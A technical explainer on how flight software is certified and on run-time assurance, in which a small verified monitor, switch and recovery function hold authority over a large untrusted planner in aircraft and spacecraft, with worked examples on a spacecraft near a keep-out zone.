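# Certifying autonomy in spacecraft and aircraft by separating the authority to act from the proposal of actions

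## How aircraft and spacecraft software is approved, and why large autonomy does not fit

Autonomy software lets an aircraft or spacecraft act without a person approving each move. Such programs plan routes, choose landing sites, avoid traffic and dock with other vehicles. Many are very large, and some contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Before such a program may control a vehicle that can kill people, its makers must convince whoever approves it that it is safe enough. Nobody has a satisfactory way to do this directly for the largest programs or those that use learning. An indirect way is to let the large program only propose actions and to give authority over the actuators (the motors, valves and control surfaces that move the vehicle) to a much smaller mechanism, which permits, replaces or stops each proposal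 and is simple enough to specify and check thoroughly. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance.

The case for separating the authority to act from the proposal of actions depends on how ordinary flight software is approved. In civil aviation, a regulator outside the company must find that a design meets the airworthiness rules. This regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both follow the same chain of reasoning, from what could happen to the people on board down to single lines of code.

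### From hazard to line of code in an aircraft

The company seeking approval first lists the aircraft's functions and grades each possible failure by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety rule for systems in large aeroplanes, defines five grades. A failure with no safety effect may inconvenience passengers. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A hazardous one leaves the crew too burdened to do their work reliably, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people. A catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Worse failures must be rarer, and a catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

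The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one such accident in ten million hours for all these faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was onerous, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion hours. The FAA keeps the figure as a guideline because the safety record under it has been acceptable. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

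Designers must assume that any single element will fail, however low the probability, and show that the result is not catastrophic. The only exceptions are a few physically implausible failures. Failures that the company cannot show to be independent of each other count as a single failure. Two computers on a shared power supply therefore do not count as redundant if the supply can disable both.

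Two documents describe how to carry this through a whole aircraft. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published new editions of both in December 2023. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, including how to write requirements, check that they are complete and pass them down to subsystems. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment that runs alongside development, starting with the list of graded failures. Engineers then draw fault trees, which trace a feared event back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. They use these to decide where the design needs redundancy and how much unreliability each part may contribute. They also search separately for shared causes of failure: problems affecting everything in one compartment, outside events such as a bird strike or a burst turbine, and faults common to all copies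 of a part, such as a bug in software that every flight computer runs. When the design is finished, they repeat the fault-tree calculation with real failure data. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) offers recommendations on parts of the new edition that need explaining before engineers can apply them.

Software is an odd case in this scheme because nobody has to calculate the probability that it will go wrong. The FAA distinguishes failures, where a part stops working as intended, from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Exhaustive tests can expose the errors in simple equipment. The agency concedes that testing complex equipment this way may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic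 work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The more severe the possible harm, the more of this work the developers must do.

DO-178C sets how much assurance work software needs. EUROCAE and the American body RTCA completed the standard in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the rules. Each of its five levels has a set number of objectives. Some objectives require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work cannot be the person who produced it.

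| Worst effect of a failure | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 (no analysis needed) | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but Level A requires far more independent checking. The amount of work drops most between Levels C and D.

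Much of that work goes into traceability. Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes hard on the controls. At the upper levels, developers break this into detailed requirements that fix the force, the delay and the warning tone. They then link each detailed requirement to the lines of source code that implement it, the tests that exercise it and the test results. Developers can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find any that serves no requirement and so may do something unintended.

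Structural coverage is a second check on the same thing. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a warning sounds only when the aircraft is low, descending fast and has its wheels up, four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one for each condition made false. Testing every combination would take eight, and the gap widens quickly as conditions are added. Code that the tests never exercise points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

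All of this assumes that someone wrote down what the software should do before writing it. For decades, that assumption was too obvious to mention.

### Spacecraft, where the owner of the risk sets the rules

No single outside body certifies spacecraft the way the FAA or EASA certifies airliners. Governments license launches and radio frequencies, but it is mostly up to the mission's owner to judge whether the flight software is good enough. The large space agencies have written their own rules, which are much like aviation's.

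NASA's engineering rules for software are in NPR 7150.2. A briefing on those rules explains that the class of a piece of software depends on how the agency uses it and how critical the larger system is (NASA, 2024). Class A covers software for spacecraft that carry people, and Class B includes software for uncrewed spacecraft and large research aircraft. The lower classes include mission support and research code, down to office software in Class F. If two classes seem to fit, NASA tells projects to use the higher one. Engineers and safety staff have separate lines of appeal in a dispute, and the agency's chief engineer makes the final decision on definitions.

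NASA decides separately, under NASA-STD-8739.8, whether software is safety-critical. NASA's handbook chapter *Classification and Safety-Criticality* treats this decision as independent of the software's classification, so every program gets two labels. The software of an expensive uncrewed probe can rank high in classification and still endanger nobody. For safety-critical software, revision D of NPR 7150.2 requires the same coverage of conditions and decisions that DO-178C requires only for Level A. NASA also requires independent verification and validation for the software of its crewed and most expensive missions, in which an organisation separate from the developer checks the work.

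The European Space Agency (ESA) uses ECSS-Q-ST-80C, from a family of standards that European agencies and companies share. It sorts software into four criticality categories by the consequences of a malfunction. Category A software can contribute to a catastrophe such as loss of life, and Category B software to critical consequences such as loss of the mission. Category C covers major damage to the mission, and Category D covers minor or negligible effects. A third party must verify software in Categories A and B. An aviation engineer would notice that software can fall in Category B even if its failure could not hurt anyone, because space agencies grade the loss of a spacecraft as well as the loss of life.

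Launch is the exception to self-government because a stray rocket threatens people who never agreed to the risk. Range safety offices, which the US Space Force runs at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg and NASA runs at Wallops Island in Virginia, can refuse a launch or end a flight that leaves its corridor. For each commercial launch, the FAA's licensing rule limits expected public casualties to 0.0001 and the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million. These offices are concerned with where debris lands, so a rocket can destroy itself and its payload over empty ocean and still meet their requirements.

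The agency funding a space project may therefore accept the risk of software that it cannot fully assure if only its own uncrewed vehicle is at stake. An aircraft maker does not have this freedom. Once people are on board or underneath, both industries face the same difficulty.

### Why flying it for longer does not help

One alternative to most of this would be to fly the software for long enough and count the failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out what that would take. They model a program as receiving a stream of inputs and giving a wrong answer to some small, constant fraction of them. Failures then arrive at random with a fixed average rate of λ per hour, and the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT).

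To claim with 95% confidence that software has a failure rate below λ per hour, a tester must run it without failure for long enough that a program with failure rate λ would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. The chance of lasting T hours is e^(−λT), so T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years without any failures or changes to the software.

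By the same formula, less severe failures require far shorter runs. For a major failure, which is limited to one in 100,000 per hour, the run is 300,000 hours, and a hundred such aircraft would log that in a year. The required hours are impractical only for the top grades, but those are the ones that matter for software in control of the vehicle.

Butler and Finelli also argued against the obvious shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from each of six programs in an experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before a system handling ten inputs a second could meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other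 five programs, finding the last bug they would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the majority answer wins. If each version fails once in a million executions, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the chance of a majority failing together is roughly one in 100 million per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can refute independence for moderately reliable programs but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones, because that would mean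 waiting for coincidences that occur once in thousands of years.

The argument has one gap, which they found themselves. A system that receives one input a day needs only about 1.3 years of testing if a tester can replay each input in a tenth of a second. This does not help with flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they follow a standard and never try. He grants that quantifying it will not be practical everywhere. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest reliability claims are scientifically justified. None of this supports claiming a one-in-a-billion failure probability for a flight controller.

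Regulators have never required a measured failure rate for airliner software. They rely on development assurance instead, so confidence in Level A code rests on engineering judgement about how people developed it, supported by a good service record. A program that cannot go through this process has no other basis for approval.

### Learned software and the missing chain

A neural network cannot go through the approval process as it stands. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, developers can easily write a top-level requirement, such as detecting the runway at three kilometres in light haze. But they cannot break that requirement down into detailed ones, because the network's behaviour lies in perhaps millions of numerical weights adjusted by training, and nobody can write a detailed requirement for one weight or say which requirement it serves. The code that runs the network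 is short and fully traceable, but reviewers learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour from it, because it does the same multiplications and additions whatever the weights are.

Coverage fails as a measure for the same reason. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), a paper from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can score 100% and the score cannot reveal missing tests. The paper adds that it is hard to show how a network will behave on data unlike its training set. The network that flies may also differ subtly from the one engineers trained, because training happens on powerful computers and flight happens on small ones.

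Developers test the network on fresh images, but this is counting failures again, and the same arithmetic applies. At ten images a second, and if every wrong answer counts as a failure, one failure in a billion hours means one wrong answer in about 36 trillion images. The test images would also have to resemble the images the camera will capture in service, which is hard to establish for weather.

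The standards bodies recognised the problem early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" from a joint committee with EUROCAE, compares the existing software, hardware and system standards with the way developers build learned components. SAE International describes it as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used" for such components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a slightly narrower conclusion from the document, that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the problem to conventional techniques' assumption that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

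Progress since then has been slow. The joint committee published a taxonomy in December 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August 2025 on a draft of the standard itself, which SAE numbers ARP6983. That month, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for an FAA meeting. The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on supporting information, use cases and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) are due in mid-2027. EASA is writing regulations in parallel, and in September 2026 it was still working through comments on its first proposal, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

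Collins Aerospace and the FAA have, however, agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins deliberately chose this function as a trial at Level D, where a bad answer does little harm and the pilot can ignore it. Software that flies the vehicle belongs at the strictest levels, A and B, where EASA will at first accept no learned components.

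Large autonomy that people wrote by hand avoids the second obstacle in principle. A route planner that searches thousands of possible manoeuvres has requirements, and its lines of code trace to them. However, it faces too many combinations of weather, traffic, terrain and failed equipment to test them all. Full coverage of the search code shows that every branch ran during testing, but not that the resulting plan will be safe in each combination. A company is allowed to take such a program through all 71 objectives, but the work grows with the code, and the developers would have to repeat much of it whenever they improved the planner.

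Developers can get around both obstacles by limiting what the large program can do when it is wrong, instead of trying to show that it is right. The FAA hints at this approach in a remark about equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software may be complex, but it can fail in only a few ways: false alerts, misleading information, or no prediction at all. A program that controls the actuators directly has no such limit on how it can fail, because it can command anything. If a small piece of software between the two checks each command against a stated limit and has a safe manoeuvre ready, the large program can do only the harm that the small piece lets through. The small piece can then have complete requirements, a full trace and perhaps a mathematical proof, but it has to be built for that from the start. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that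 formal specification and verification will be tractable only for a system whose design lends itself to them.

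## Dividing the system into a proposer and an authority mechanism

In 2021, the international standards organisation ASTM published an aviation standard for run-time assurance, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which engineers call F3269-21. The committee behind it works on unmanned aircraft and had drones in mind, though parts of the standard may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

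The large program is the proposer, and the small part that controls the actuators is the authority mechanism. The authority mechanism consists of a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The monitor checks the vehicle's state or the proposed action against a stated safety rule. The recovery function is a simple behaviour, such as braking or climbing, that takes over when the monitor rejects a proposal.

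### The parts and what passes between them

ASTM calls the proposer a "complex function". The term covers anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network, a planner too large to trace, or a purchased autopilot whose maker will not release the source code. A person can also be the proposer or the recovery function.

| Part | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
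| Proposer (ASTM: complex function) | Whatever data its designers choose | A proposed action |
| Input manager | Assured and unassured data | Data that the assured parts may use |
| Monitor (ASTM: safety monitor) | Data from the input manager and, in some designs, the proposed action | A choice of source: the proposer or a particular recovery function |
| Recovery function | Data from the input manager | An action meant to keep the vehicle safe |
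| Switch | All the candidate actions and the monitor's choice | One action, which goes to the vehicle |

Suppose a small spacecraft is inspecting a space station and must stay out of a zone around it. A learned planner uses camera images to propose a forward burn. Meanwhile, the input manager collects position and speed readings and checks whether they are consistent. If two position readings taken a second apart differ by 10 m while the speed reads 0.3 m/s, at least one reading is wrong. ASTM calls this kind of test dynamic consistency. The monitor uses the cleaned data to determine whether the burn is acceptable and signals the switch which source to use. The switch then passes only one command to the thrusters, either the planner's burn or the recovery function's braking command.

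The monitor uses two sets of limits. The vehicle must never cross the predefined bounds, and ASTM counts crossing them as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds and determines when the recovery function takes over. The gap between the threshold and the bounds gives the recovery function time and space to work.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that wrote this edition of the standard, of which they were members. They allow the monitor either to watch only how the vehicle behaves or to inspect the proposer's output as well. Inspecting the output gives an earlier warning but exposes the monitor to data from unassured software, and a malformed command might crash a carelessly written monitor. While drafting, the group was still discussing whether proposals should go through the input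 manager first. In either design, they write, the designer must protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data.

The assured parts need the same assurance level that the proposer's job would have required. If a mistake in steering could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager all have to meet the strictest level. Developers lose the advantage of having less to assure if the monitor's job is hard. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) objects that the monitor generally has to make decisions under uncertainty and may need to be complex, or even learned, in which case assuring it is at least as difficult as assuring the proposer. The division therefore works best where engineers can state the safety rule briefly and measure what it refers to, as with "stay out of this zone" but not "land somewhere sensible".

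A rule is also useless without a way to recover when the proposer breaks it. For every condition in which the proposer will operate, Nagarajan and colleagues require a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the vehicle safe. The designer sets out the intended operating conditions, such as the range of speeds and altitudes, and looks for any that lack a working monitor or recovery function. The designer must then add what is missing or exclude those conditions from the vehicle's operation.

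Vehicles with several monitors need a way to settle conflicts, such as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes two approaches. Separate monitors are easier to verify and upgrade, but an aircraft that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground but still cross the boundary. One integrated monitor could pick a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would greatly increase cost and development time. The ASTM group put this arbitration in the monitor so that the switch always receives one unambiguous choice.

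### Why the proposer must have no other path to the actuators

If the planner in the inspection spacecraft could also send commands straight to the thrusters, a burn could happen even after the monitor rejected it. Less obvious paths could also defeat the monitor. A proposer that shares memory with the monitor could overwrite the trigger threshold, and one that shares a processor could use up the computing time that the check needs.

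Computer security researchers worked out the principle first. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, handle every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

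Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any program able to skip the check is part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, a user's program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The security mechanism therefore included an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too large to analyse. By the same reasoning, a thruster driver, maintenance port or "temporary" override that bypasses a spacecraft's monitor is part of the authority mechanism, and its developers must provide the same evidence for it as for the rest of that mechanism.

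Separate hardware can close off the hidden paths. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, describes a design called BlueBox that runs an untrusted controller on one core and a formally verified safety controller on a second, isolated core. The safety controller blocks any command that would, for instance, flip a drone over or take it out of its permitted area.

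John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked in the 1980s whether the same idea could prevent accidents as well as leaks. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) concluded that a small kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. Faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, are still possible. For example, a kernel that can only block commands can stop an aircraft from diving but cannot make it pull up.

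Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, tried the idea on two real machines in 1994. One was an experimental brain surgery device that uses magnetic coils to steer a small magnet, called a seed, through the patient's brain. The other was their university's research reactor. They wrote 42 safety policies for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. For example, if the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second, the current in the coils must drop to zero. An X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it can switch on, and the reactor's control rods may not withdraw faster than 1.5 mm per second.

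They put the kernel between the application software and every device, so that it would enforce its policies whatever the application did. They contrasted this with earlier "safety kernels", which offered protective services but relied on the application to use them properly. They found the policies for the two machines so similar in form that they thought one kernel might serve both, with different settings. They planned for their prototype to enforce only six kinds of policy, those closest to the operation of the devices, because the devices are what hurt people and every extra policy makes the kernel harder to assure.

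Some of these policies require actions as well as refusing commands, such as dropping the coil current to zero or, in the reactor, adjusting the regulating rod at least once a second. Control engineers also needed a safeguard that could act. In the 1990s, Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and Bruce Krogh at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, trusted one and switches to the simple one when the system approaches danger. Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to let engineers safely test new controllers and replace old ones while a critical system was running.

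Simplex let the small trusted part take actions as well as forbid them, and aviation run-time assurance grew out of it. In a 2014 poster, Barron Associates, an engineering company working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, cited Simplex as its starting point and added several recovery actions and separate monitors for each level of control. ASTM published the first edition of its standard in 2017.

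### The condition for permitting an action

The monitor must check whether the recovery function could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over, not just whether the vehicle is obeying the safety rule at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car obeys the rule because it has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The states from which the recovery function can keep the vehicle safe are the recoverable set, written R below.

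R must have two properties:

1. Every state in R obeys the safety rule.
2. If the vehicle is in R and the recovery function takes over, the vehicle stays in R.

The monitor then permits a proposed action only if every state it could lead to before the next check lies in R. Otherwise, the recovery function acts until the next check.

This is enough to keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, which can be shown by induction. Suppose the vehicle is in R at the first check, and consider any check at which it is in R. If the monitor permits the proposed action, it has tested that every state up to and including the next check lies in R. If it refuses, the recovery function acts and property 2 keeps the vehicle in R. Either way, the vehicle is still in R at the next check, where the same argument applies. It therefore never leaves R, and by property 1 it never breaks the safety rule.

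The safety proof requires no assumptions about the proposer, so it holds for a good planner, a planner with a bug, a badly trained neural network, or a program that picks commands at random. If the proposer crashes and sends nothing, the monitor can treat this as a refused proposal. Because the proof does not depend on the proposer, it does not become harder as the proposer grows, and developers need not repeat it when they change the proposer, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

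It does assume that the vehicle starts in R, the recovery function works, nothing bypasses the switch, and the monitor measures the vehicle's state correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the division to perception, where an otherwise correct check can fail because the sensors missed something.

The condition includes the word "could" because one action can lead to a range of states, all of which must lie in R. A thruster may deliver slightly more force than commanded, or a gust may push an aircraft sideways. The simplest algorithm in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial predicts a single next state from an exact model and tests whether that state is safe. For a real vehicle, they recommend instead predicting a set of states large enough to contain every possible outcome. If a refusal takes time to reach the actuators, the period "before the next check" must extend until a refusal at that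 check would take effect.

A vehicle can be safe in this sense without achieving anything. If a spacecraft's proposer always outputs commands to fly into the station, the spacecraft will just keep braking. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the proposer.

Finding R is usually the hard part. For simple vehicles, engineers can work out a formula in advance, and the monitor only has to evaluate it. For complicated ones, the monitor can predict during flight the state that the proposed action would lead to, then simulate the recovery function from there. It permits the action only if the simulated path obeys the safety rule throughout and ends somewhere that the designers have already shown to be safe. A helicopter or drone could end at rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the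 air, so it might end in a circle at a safe height. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses elliptical orbits around the other spacecraft, on which a vehicle can stay without using fuel.

With simulation, designers don't have to describe the whole of R, but it takes more computing during flight, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Designers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger safe end region beforehand. The method cannot give its guarantee for some vehicles because they have no adequate safe state within reach.

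### A spacecraft near a keep-out boundary

Suppose the inspection spacecraft is moving straight towards the boundary of the keep-out zone at 0.30 m/s. Its planner could, at worst, accelerate it towards the boundary at 0.05 m/s². The recovery function fires the braking thrusters, which slow the spacecraft at 0.02 m/s². The interval between checks and the delay before braking takes effect total 1.5 s, and the measured position may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. How far from the boundary must the authority mechanism intervene?

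If the monitor lets the planner continue, the planner might use full acceleration for the whole 1.5 s before braking can begin. The spacecraft would travel

0.30 × 1.5 + ½ × 0.05 × 1.5² = 0.51 m

and would then be moving at 0.30 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.375 m/s. Stopping from a speed v with a deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is

0.375² / (2 × 0.02) = 3.52 m.

Adding the 0.5 m of possible position error gives 4.52 m. The monitor can let the planner continue while the measured distance is greater than this, but must hand control to the recovery function when the distance falls to that threshold.

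This example applies the general condition to specific numbers. The recoverable set contains every combination of distance and speed for which the true distance to the boundary is at least v²/(2b). Accelerating towards the boundary always reduces the margin, so if the state at the end of the 1.5 s is recoverable, every earlier state in that interval is too. The monitor therefore only needs to test the final state.

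A threshold set at the stopping distance for the current speed, 0.30²/(2 × 0.02) = 2.25 m, is too short. Even with a perfect position reading, the spacecraft would cross the boundary at about 0.27 m/s if the planner were commanding full acceleration, nearly as fast as it was moving when the monitor tripped.

The line moves a long way when the authority mechanism gets slower or weaker:

| Case | Travel before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Intervene at |
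|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.51 m | 0.375 m/s | 3.52 m | 4.52 m |
| Check and delay total 3 s | 1.13 m | 0.45 m/s | 5.06 m | 6.69 m |
| Braking at 0.01 m/s² | 0.51 m | 0.375 m/s | 7.03 m | 8.04 m |
| Both | 1.13 m | 0.45 m/s | 10.13 m | 11.75 m |

Doubling the time adds 2.17 m, most of it extra braking distance, because the planner has longer to build up speed. Halving the braking thrust adds 3.52 m, while doubling the position error would add only half a metre. A team that wants its planner to work closer to the station would therefore gain more from better thrusters or a faster check than from a more accurate position sensor.

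However, more frequent checks use more computing time, which is scarce on small vehicles. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes designing a backup controller for each of several checking rates and choosing between them according to the vehicle's state, so that the vehicle stays safe without always running at the fastest rate.

The 4.52 m figure also assumes that the monitor does not inspect the planner's commands and must allow for the worst one. If the monitor inspects each command, and the switch holds that command unchanged until the next decision takes effect, the monitor can allow a shorter distance. A command to coast at 0.30 m/s requires 0.45 m of travel and 2.25 m of braking, so with the position error added, the monitor could permit it down to 3.20 m. Both calculations depend on correct figures for acceleration, braking,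 delay and error, which other parts of the vehicle have to guarantee.

### Four ways to intervene

The Simplex approach switches to a backup controller. It takes little computation, and engineers can test the few possible responses thoroughly. But the switch is abrupt. Near the threshold, the spacecraft might brake, return to the permitted region, accelerate and brake again, several times a minute. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out hardware. They can reduce it by setting a separate condition for handing control back, such as waiting until the vehicle has stopped or a person has looked at the problem. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of mechanism latched, whereas an unlatched one returns control as soon as the danger condition clears.

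An authority mechanism can instead alter the command as little as possible. A filter replaces the switch and looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed. The usual tool is a control barrier function, h(x), which is a formula that is zero or positive when the state x is in the recoverable set and negative outside it. For a vehicle whose state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u under an action u, the filter chooses the u that minimises

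‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term of the inequality is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Far inside the recoverable set, α(h) is large and the vehicle may approach the edge quickly. As the vehicle gets closer, the permitted rate of approach shrinks. At the edge, h may not fall, so the vehicle cannot leave the set.

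For the inspection spacecraft, let d be the distance to the boundary, v the approach speed, b the braking deceleration and u the acceleration towards the boundary. Then h = 2bd − v², and if α(h) is simply 0.2h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 0.2 × (2bd − v²)/(2v) − b.

At 0.30 m/s, ignoring the delay and position error, the limit at 10 m is 0.083 m/s², so the filter passes a request for 0.05 m/s² unchanged. At 4.5 m, it cuts the same request to 0.01 m/s². It brakes at half strength at 3 m and at full strength at 2.25 m. A multiplier larger than 0.2 makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

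Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on a vehicle whose controller demanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The switch went from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the filter eased off gradually and stayed slightly further from the limit. Dunlap and colleagues, writing about spacecraft docking, also describe the filter as smoother and the switch as simpler and faster to compute. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters and favours Simplex for vehicles with little computing power. Both views may be right, since a filter that is smooth in continuous mathematics can behave less smoothly on a computer that updates it only at intervals.

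The filter also fails differently, because its calculation may have no solution. At the edge of the recoverable set, the spacecraft needs its full 0.02 m/s² of braking. If a weakened thruster can deliver only 0.015 m/s², no action satisfies the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for that case, so a team that chooses a filter may also have to assure a recovery function.

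Both approaches judge one action at a time. A monitor can also approve a whole plan before the vehicle begins it. The proposer submits a sequence of commands that ends in a safe state, such as "coast for four seconds, brake to a stop, hold position". The monitor simulates the sequence and, if every point obeys the safety rule, stores the plan and lets the vehicle follow it. Meanwhile, the proposer prepares the next plan. If the new plan fails the check or arrives too late, the vehicle completes its current plan and ends in a safe state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes versions of this method that check command sequences entirely in flight and fall back on stored safe profiles when time runs out.

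With this approach, Hobbs and colleagues point out, even unassured software such as a neural network or a complex optimiser can search for recovery paths, because the monitor checks each path before the vehicle relies on it. The assured part then needs only an accurate simulator, a checker and the ability to follow a stored plan. However, the monitor must predict further ahead and allow for changes after approval, since a plan that was safe when approved may not be safe ten seconds later if another vehicle has moved into the way. Designers can also combine approval with faster checks. In one layered drone design in the same tutorial, separate monitors check task allocation, waypoints, guidance commands and the aircraft's stability.

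The most drastic authority mechanism stops the vehicle altogether. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one for an unmanned cargo aircraft that the German Aerospace Center studied for low flights over thinly populated land. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the mechanism ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot go on to fly over people. The recovery function has very little to do, so it is relatively easy to assure. But ending the flight sacrifices the aircraft and is acceptable only where the wreckage can fall harmlessly, so it is not an option for an airliner.

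The authority mechanism needs a recoverable set even when its fallback is to crash the aircraft, because the aircraft must still come down inside the permitted area. If a drone is flying level at 20 m/s and 100 m above the ground when its motors stop, it takes about 4.5 s to fall and travels about 90 m forward, ignoring wind and air resistance. If the check and the motor cut-off take another second, the authority mechanism has to start the check at least 110 m before the edge of the permitted area.

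## Contracts: what the authority mechanism may assume and must guarantee

The inspection spacecraft's 4.52 m intervention distance depends on four figures: braking of at least 0.02 m/s², acceleration of at most 0.05 m/s², a reaction time of at most 1.5 s and a position error of at most 0.5 m. The thrusters, sensors and computer that determine these figures may come from several companies. Engineers record such dependencies in contracts, which state what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

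### How contracts fit together

In the formal theory, a behaviour is a complete history of every signal in the system. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumption and G is the set that meet the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if all of its behaviours in A are also in G. A behaviour outside A therefore cannot violate the contract. For example, if a braking system's contract assumes that there is propellant in the tank, the system does not violate the contract by failing to brake when the tank is empty.

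*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) adapts this definition to systems that run in steps. The guarantee must hold at each step as long as the assumptions have held at every step so far. Taken strictly, this means that one bad position reading ends the monitor's obligations for the rest of the flight, even if the next reading is good. Designers who want the guarantee to survive a brief dropout must write an assumption that allows it, such as "no two consecutive readings are missing".

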